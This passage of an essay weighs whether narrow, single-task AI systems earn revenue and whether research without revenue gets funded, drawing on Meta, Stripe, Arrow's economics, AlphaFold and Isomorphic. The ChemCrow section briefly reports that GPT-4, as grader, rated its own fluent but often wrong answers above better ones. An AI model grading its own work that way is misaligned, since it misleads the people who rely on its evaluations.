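Some of the most profitable single-task systems are becoming less narrow. Meta used to run many separate advert models, such as one for clicks in one part of Facebook and another for purchases on Instagram. In 2023 it introduced Lattice, a design that trains one model on several of these tasks together. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, said in October 2025 that the company had cut about 100 models by combining smaller ones.

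Meta also built a much larger advert model called GEM, which learns from adverts and people's ordinary activity on its apps. GEM is too expensive to run for every advert choice, so Meta uses it to train hundreds of smaller models, which still choose the adverts. Meta's engineers wrote in November 2025 that GEM had raised conversions by 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook's main feed in the second quarter of that year.

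Stripe made a bigger claim in May 2025. It had used separate models for jobs such as spotting fraud and predicting disputed payments, then trained a single model on tens of billions of payments. The model turns each payment into a list of numbers, with similar payments getting similar lists, and other programs can use these lists for different jobs. One such job is detecting card testing, in which criminals make small purchases to find out which stolen card numbers still work. Stripe said that its detection rate for these attacks on large businesses rose from 59% to 97%. That would be an impressive gain, but a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a program that flagged every payment would detect every attack.

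These are the companies' own claims, and no outsider seems to have tested them. If the claims are right, training on related tasks helps, and the new models no longer meet the strict definition of a single-task system. They are still far from general capability, since Stripe's model handles only payments and Meta's handles only adverts. Meta has also tried using language models to work out what Instagram users like. TheWrap reports that an early trial raised one kind of conversion by 1%, so general models have not yet transformed this part of the business.

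### Narrowness or the size of the market?

The table compares businesses that sell narrow predictions or depend on them. The periods differ, so it is useful only for rough comparisons.

| Task | Business | Revenue | Link between the revenue and the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing chess | Stockfish | no sales | free to everyone |
| Measuring blood flow in the heart | HeartFlow | $126 million in 2024 | close |
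| Approving online orders | Riskified | $328 million in 2024 | close |
| Driving taxis | Waymo | at most $372 million in one quarter | customers also pay for the car |
| Scoring borrowers | FICO's scores division | $1.17 billion in a year | close, but lenders had little choice |
| Ranking adverts | Meta | $64.6 billion in one quarter | unknown, probably a small part |

All of these systems are narrow, so narrowness can't explain why their revenue ranges from nothing to tens of billions of dollars. Market size explains more of the difference. Companies worldwide spend about $1 trillion a year on advertising, while few people would pay for a chess engine now that the best one is free.

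It would be circular to call a market large because somebody has made money in it. A fairer test is what people spent on the task before the AI system existed. By that test, advertising, taxis and cancer care are all clearly large markets. Watson is an important exception because the size of the cancer care market did not help IBM, whose product didn't do the job well enough. Waymo's product works most of the time but still costs more to provide than it brings in.

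A better test would also compare a narrow and a broad system in the same market. The closest available evidence is from Meta, which claims that broader training gave GEM 3% to 5% more conversions. The two medical products, which are about equally narrow, differed by a factor of about a hundred. The exact ratio is unreliable because there are only a handful of cases and some of the numbers come from companies with something to sell. But a developer who wants revenue should probably consider how much people will pay for the task before considering how many other tasks the system can do. General-purpose models fit this pattern too, since one model can sell into many markets.

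## Whether research without revenue gets done, and what it is worth

Step 4 of the argument is that nobody pursues research that earns little. Since the late 1950s, economists have defended the weaker claim that companies spend less on research than would be best for society as a whole. This is consistent with a lot of unprofitable research being done, and it helps explain who pays for it.

### Why companies fund too little research

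Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) argues that a company pays the full cost of a research project but collects only the benefits that reach its own products. Basic research, which aims at understanding rather than a particular product, often has unexpected uses, so much of the benefit goes to other people. Nelson expected companies with many kinds of products to do more basic research, because a surprising result is more likely to suit one of their products. One of his examples was the chemical company Du Pont, where Wallace Carothers began studying long molecules with no product in mind. His work led to nylon, which Du Pont was well placed to sell.

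Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argues that nobody can insure against the risk of research, because a researcher who gets paid for failing has less reason to succeed. A large company can partly solve this by running many projects at once and using the profits from the successes to cover the losses from the failures.

Knowledge is also hard to sell. Buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Patents only partly help. If someone discovers that a certain metal resists heat, a patent might cover uses of that metal, but another inventor who hears about the discovery and tests related metals also benefits, probably without paying. And because copying knowledge costs almost nothing, any price high enough to reward the inventor excludes some people who could have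 used it.

Arrow showed that inventors have too little incentive even if they can charge for every use. Suppose, with made-up figures, that competing firms make a product for $60 a unit and sell it at cost. Buyers would take 100 units if it were free and one fewer for each dollar of the price, so they buy 40. An inventor then finds a cheaper way to make it and charges the firms a royalty on each unit.

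| | Small invention | Large invention |
|---|---|---|
| New cost per unit | $50 | $10 |
| Most profitable royalty | $10 | $45 |
| Price to buyers | $60 | $55 |
| Units sold | 40 | 45 |
| Inventor's income | $400 | $2,025 |
| Total benefit if the invention were free | $450 | $3,250 |

The inventor receives 89% of the possible benefit from the small invention but 62% from the large one. If the large invention costs $2,000 to develop, the inventor will go ahead. If it costs $2,500, no profit-seeking inventor will develop it, even though people would be $750 better off if somebody paid for it and gave it away.

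The theory therefore predicts some research, but too little. Arrow concluded that governments, or other bodies that don't have to make a profit, need to pay for some of it, and he pointed out that they always had. He expected companies to neglect basic research most, because its results are useful mainly to other researchers. Many game-playing programs are similar, because nobody buys them and their main value is in methods that other people can copy. A company that improves its own advert ranking keeps much more of the benefit.

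In *Back to Basics*, Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde (2019) tried to measure the problem using French firms' research spending from 2000 to 2006. As Nelson had predicted, firms active in more industries put a larger share of their research money into basic research. The researchers estimated that firms ignore 68% of the benefits that basic research in one industry brings to others. They also found that firms do too much applied research, and calculated that the best policy would subsidise basic research by 49% and applied research by 11%. These percentages depend on a model of the whole economy, and the data are older than modern AI, so the direction of the result is more useful than the exact numbers.

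Nelson later thought the theory left a lot out. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006), he argued that it is misleading to treat universities and public laboratories merely as a response to market failures. Universities have their own traditions, and scientists care about what other scientists think. If he is right, low revenue is a poor guide to whether a university will do a piece of research, because revenue was never the main reason for doing it.

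### Projects that companies closed

OpenAI's move away from games is weaker evidence for step 4 than it first appears, because the company's spokesperson gave no financial reason for it. The spokesperson told VentureBeat in early 2022 that OpenAI hadn't been using games as benchmarks "as much anymore" and was turning to other areas, including language. IBM's Ruchir Puri gave the same site a reason that was at least partly commercial, saying that building AI around game benchmarks was a somewhat narrow strategy now that businesses were adopting AI.

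OpenAI also decided in October 2020 to close its robotics team, which had trained the robot hand with OpenAI Five's code. The news came out the following July. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* quotes Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, who said that a shortage of data had held robotics back while other fields had plenty. Slashdot's *OpenAI Disbands Its Robotics Research Team* (2021) reproduces a statement in which the company said that other approaches, such as reinforcement learning with human feedback, led to faster progress in its research. Money may have played some part, since Zaremba called the decision the best one from the company's perspective, but a laboratory that cared only about knowledge could have made the same choice.

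The closure was also temporary. Wodecki (2024), in *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown*, reports that OpenAI was hiring a new robotics team to train models that combine language with other kinds of input, for use in its partners' robots.

Meta's closure of its protein team fits step 4 better. The team had built ESMFold, which predicted protein structures 60 times faster than AlphaFold but less accurately. The Decoder's *Meta abandons protein-folding AI project, focusing on commercial generative AI instead* relays a *Financial Times* report, based on unnamed sources, that about a dozen researchers had to leave in the spring of 2023.

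After Meta cut his AI biology research team, Alexander Rives continued its work at EvolutionaryScale, a start-up he founded, which raised $142 million (Goldman, 2024, *Meta axed his AI biology research team*). Biohub, a non-profit organisation started by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, then recruited the team (Rosetta Commons, 2026, *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution*). In May 2026 Rives's group at Biohub released ESMFold2 and a free atlas of 1.1 billion predicted protein structures. The atlas has over 800 million more structures than the AlphaFold database (Scientific American, *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*).

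Zuckerberg's company, Meta, dropped the research, and his charity later paid for it. This is roughly what Arrow's theory predicts. But it is only one case, and it may not be typical. Few charities have a founder that rich, and teams that close for good attract less attention than teams that find new money.

### Whether AI research has narrowed

A few closures can't show what is happening to the whole field. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), by Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos, used the text of research papers posted online to sort them by topic and measure how widely they were spread. It found that the variety of AI research had stopped growing in the years before the study. Research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic research and had more influence, as measured partly by citations. Company researchers concentrated on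 deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power.

This supports the idea that commercial interest steers research. It doesn't show that the neglected topics were shrinking, because the field was growing quickly, and a topic with a falling share of papers can still have more papers each year. The study also came out before ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover the largest shift of money.

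Companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. Universities still produced more of the most highly cited papers than companies did. Counting models exaggerates companies' dominance in research, since a large model costs far more than most research, but it is a fair measure of who can afford to test an idea at full scale.

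In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, gave another reason for narrowing. She argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't the best idea. Researchers had most of the ingredients of deep learning by the end of the 1980s, but processors then were badly suited to it. The chips that eventually made it practical were designed for video games. She describes how Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

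Companies now design chips specifically for the calculations that today's networks need. A researcher whose idea needs different calculations may therefore have to accept slow experiments, which can make a good idea look bad. Judging a method by its results so far can be misleading for this reason.

In 2025, a commenter on *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* wrote that many new designs could compete with transformers if somebody invested in them, but added, "It just isn't worth the risk while the transformer gold-mine is still open." Another user disagreed because none of these designs had yet outperformed even a small version of GPT-2 of the same size. HRM-Text has since weakened that objection by outperforming an ordinary transformer trained with the same amount of computation. A $1,500 training run was enough to show that the design could handle language, although competing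 with the leading models would cost far more.

### AlphaFold, from free database to drug company

AlphaFold is the best-known counterexample to step 4. DeepMind entered the first version in the CASP contest in 2018 and won decisively with the second in 2020. It had no product to sell during those years. DeepMind has not published what AlphaFold cost, but the whole company lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of its debts that year.

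In 2021 DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, opened a free database of predicted structures. The database grew from about 350,000 structures to more than 200 million in a year. DeepMind says more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries had used AlphaFold by November 2025. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

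The number of users doesn't show how much the program helped them. DeepMind cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, which found that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. This is surprising, because predictions could have replaced some experiments. However, these scientists may have been unusually active already, and it is hard to correct for that fully without assigning the program to people at random.

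Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* says that Hassabis's decision to release AlphaFold for free reportedly caused friction inside Google, because AlphaFold had brought prestige but little direct revenue. In the summer of 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had dissolved the team. Most of the original authors had moved to other work, including projects built on Gemini, and nearly a quarter had left, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, said that its strategy of organising projects around single grand challenges "has evolved".

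Two outside scientists whom Scientific American interviewed thought DeepMind had finished what it set out to do. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, said the company had picked a problem on which it could clearly see whether it had succeeded, and then succeeded. Debora Marks of Harvard said she would have done the same. A supporter of step 4 could say instead that the money ran out in the end, and both explanations may be partly true. Either way, Alphabet paid for the work for years, the database is still open, and other groups have built their own versions.

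Alphabet can also earn money from the research through Isomorphic Labs, a drug design company it launched in 2021. Eli Lilly paid the company $45 million at the start of a partnership in January 2024 and could pay up to $1.7 billion more if the work succeeds, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*. Less than 3% of the total is guaranteed. Novartis and Johnson & Johnson have also signed agreements with the company.

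Investors have put much more money into Isomorphic than drug companies have paid it. Isomorphic raised $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and another $5 billion in November 2026, its second multibillion-dollar round in six months (Taylor, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round*). The three rounds total $7.7 billion. As of August 2026, the company had not given a drug to anyone. Hassabis had hoped to start trials by the end of 2025, but the company moved the date to the end of 2026 (Reuters, 2026, *Google-backed Isomorphic raises $2.1 billion to scale AI-driven drug discovery*). In its November announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) still described its first drugs as heading towards trials.

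The prospect of profit has made the research less useful to outsiders. Buntz (2026), in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’*, describes how DeepMind published the first two versions of AlphaFold openly but restricted access to the code of the third, while Isomorphic keeps its own system, IsoDDE, entirely private. The company says IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases in one benchmark, but outside scientists can't use the system to check the result or build on it. This fits Arrow's theory that the more of a discovery's value a company keeps, the less other people get to use it.

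### Who pays before there is anything to sell

Prizes are one source of money. The ARC Prize Foundation offered more than $1 million in 2025, including $700,000 for a program that solved 85% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks within the limits on computing. Nobody won the $700,000. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau received $50,000 for her paper on the Tiny Recursive Model, which had no obvious commercial use. Prizes pay only for success, so the entrants carry all the risk. Arrow saw this drawback in any scheme that pays researchers by results. Prizes work best for research that costs little compared with the prize, such as training a small network for two days on four processors.

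A company may also spend heavily on a program that earns nothing because the publicity helps it recruit people and raise money. In an interview that VentureBeat cites, François Chollet complained that researchers pursued famous games because the public found the victories exciting, and that the work taught them little. DeepMind reportedly spent $35 million on training one version of AlphaGo. Chollet was criticizing the research, but if he is right about the motive, his complaint is also evidence against step 4.

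Investors have recently put billions into alternatives to language models. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from a news site about AI, describes several of the companies:

| Company | What it is working on | Latest reported funding |
|---|---|---|
| World Labs | models of three-dimensional worlds | $1 billion |
| AMI Labs | models that predict the effects of actions | over $1 billion |
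| Ineffable Intelligence | agents that learn by trial and error | over $1 billion |
| Odyssey | interactive simulated worlds | $310 million |
| Unreasonable Labs | language models combined with explicit rules | $13.5 million |

AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun launched, had no plans to generate revenue when it raised money. Ineffable Intelligence, which David Silver founded after leading reinforcement learning at DeepMind, had no product and probably won't have one for some time. Their funding shows that the general form of step 4 is false, and that the 2025 forum commenter underestimated investors' appetite for risk. It doesn't show that anyone will pay for another Go program, because both companies want to build broadly capable systems.

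Arrow's model offers one explanation of why newcomers take these bets. Suppose one protected monopolist made the $60 product from the example. Before the invention, it would charge $80, sell 20 units and earn a profit of $400. The large invention would raise its profit to $2,025, a gain of $1,625. An outside inventor who licensed the same invention to a competitive industry would gain the full $2,025, because she had no earlier profit to lose. The effect is probably weaker for companies that sell language models, because they compete with one another. Transformer notes that several of them are also working on world models.

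The makers of general-purpose models also funded research well before their revenue could cover it. Based on figures in its share filing, Anthropic spent about $8.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2024, excluding items such as accounting charges on its shares. It spent $2.80 in 2025 and $1.04 in the first half of 2026. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI earned about $4.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2025 and spent $6.7 billion on research and development alone. If investors had applied step 4 strictly in 2024, they would have stopped funding Anthropic shortly before its revenue rose more than tenfold in a year.

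What these investors care about is expected profit, and current revenue is only one clue to it. As a rough rule, a company will fund a project if

chance of success × present value of the profit it can keep > cost

Suppose a company is considering a project that costs $100 million and would bring in $4 billion in profit ten years from now if it worked. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that profit is worth about $1.54 billion today. With a 5% chance of success, the project is worth about $77 million, so the company turns it down. With a 10% chance, it is worth about $154 million, so the company goes ahead. If the chance is 10% but competitors would copy the result and leave the company with only a quarter of the profit, the project is worth about $39 million, and the company turns it down. The project has no revenue for ten years in all three cases, and the decision depends on the chance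 of success and the share of the profit the company would keep.

Step 4 would be more accurate as the claim that companies rarely keep funding research once they stop expecting a return in money or reputation. Some single-task research could still lose company funding for this reason. For example, a company might reasonably expect neither return from a better shogi program, but a university, a charity or a volunteer could still build one.

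### Value that never appears as revenue

Even a single-task system that earns nothing can have considerable value, some of which is given away. This contradicts the conclusion in step 5 that single-task systems are useless.

AlphaFold's database is an obvious example of research without revenue, but it is hard to put a price on. A sensible method is to estimate what its users would have paid. If 3 million people each valued access at $200, it would be worth $600 million to them. That figure is invented, but the method counts a benefit that DeepMind's accounts leave out. Valuing the database by the cost of laboratory work would give far too high a figure. If working out one protein structure in a laboratory costs $100,000, 200 million structures would come to $20 trillion, but nobody would have paid for most of them, and a prediction is not as reliable as an experiment.

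Volunteers develop the free chess engine Stockfish, and the charity that runs Lichess uses it to analyse members' games at no charge. Chess.com uses it too, so some of Stockfish's value appears in another organisation's revenue.

Weather forecasting shows how a company's free release can help a public service. DeepMind published GraphCast's code and trained weights, and the American weather agency, NOAA, adapted the model with its own data. In December 2025 NOAA began using the result, AIGFS, alongside its physics-based model. NOAA said that a 16-day AIGFS forecast needed 0.3% of the computing that the physics-based model used. It also said that the first version was worse at predicting the strength of tropical storms, so forecasters still need both models. The public gets these forecasts free, and DeepMind earns nothing when, for example, a farmer uses one to decide when to spray crops.

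Methods can be valuable even when nobody uses the system they were developed for, and the clearest example involves ChatGPT. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips of the programs' behavior they preferred. That year OpenAI also published PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm it had tested on similar tasks, and later used it to train OpenAI Five. In 2022 OpenAI combined the two methods to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

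Socher would still be right that OpenAI Five created little value outside Dota 2, because its trained network contributed nothing to ChatGPT. The value came from the algorithm and from engineers' experience of running it at a large scale. Nobody can know how long OpenAI would have taken to find these methods without games. Somebody might have developed them directly on text, perhaps a few years later. Even so, part of the revenue from language models is a return on research that once looked like play, though that revenue is not credited to any game-playing program.

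Other methods used in games have less dramatic applications elsewhere. DeepMind adapted MuZero to compress YouTube videos and reported that it cut the data needed by 4% on average. According to VentureBeat, researchers used Go-Explore, an Atari-playing system from Uber, to improve the training of a real robot arm. The search algorithms that guide characters through video games also help navigation software plan routes.

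A general-purpose model can also call a specialised program as a tool. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Andres Bran and colleagues described ChemCrow, which gave GPT-4 access to 18 chemistry tools, including programs that predict reactions and plan how to make a molecule. ChemCrow planned the production of an insect repellent and three catalysts, and an automated laboratory made them. On a set of chemistry tasks, human chemists preferred ChemCrow's answers to those of GPT-4 alone. When GPT-4 was the grader, it rated the answers from GPT-4 alone higher, although they were often wrong, if fluent.

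Isomorphic now combines its molecular models with AI agents in a similar way, and Google's "AI co-scientist", a research assistant built on Gemini, can call AlphaFold. If the general model's maker charges a subscription and the specialised program is free, all the revenue is credited to the general model, even for a task that neither could do alone. The specialised program keeps this value only as long as the general model can't match it, which may not be long for some tasks.

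### When a lack of results means little

Arguing from a lack of results is circular if nobody has spent much on getting them. People sometimes say that money spent on other kinds of system is wasted because none has matched language models. Investors who stay away for that reason deprive the alternatives of the money needed to produce results.

A small calculation shows how much the funding matters. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of being able to work. If it can, a well-funded effort has an 80% chance of producing a clear success within five years, and an unfunded effort has a 5% chance. If it can't, no effort will succeed. After five years without a success, the probability that the method can work is

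- 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), or about 17%, if it was well funded
- 0.5 × 0.95 ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5), or about 49%, if it was not

Failure is strong evidence against an approach that many researchers have tried with adequate resources, but almost no evidence against one that few have tried with poor resources. Neural networks were in the second position for a long time. By the early 1970s most AI researchers had turned to hand-written rules, and neural networks did poorly over the following years partly because few people worked on them and computers were slow.

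The same calculation also limits what supporters of a neglected idea can claim. Their 49% is no higher than the 50% they started with, so a lack of funding is not evidence for the idea. It may be evidence against the idea if well-informed investors looked closely and declined. If a few thousand dollars would be enough to show that a new design can learn language, and its inventors have had years to try, the lack of a reported success counts against the design more than it would count against a method that needs a billion dollars to test.

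Arrow concluded that, since nobody can tell at the start of a line of research which approach is best, it makes sense to fund a wide variety and drop the less promising ones as evidence comes in. The narrowing that Klinger and his colleagues described is a concern because researchers may have dropped some approaches before anyone had tested them properly.

A shortage of money can't explain why game-playing programs stayed narrow, though, because DeepMind and OpenAI gave theirs large budgets and excellent engineers.
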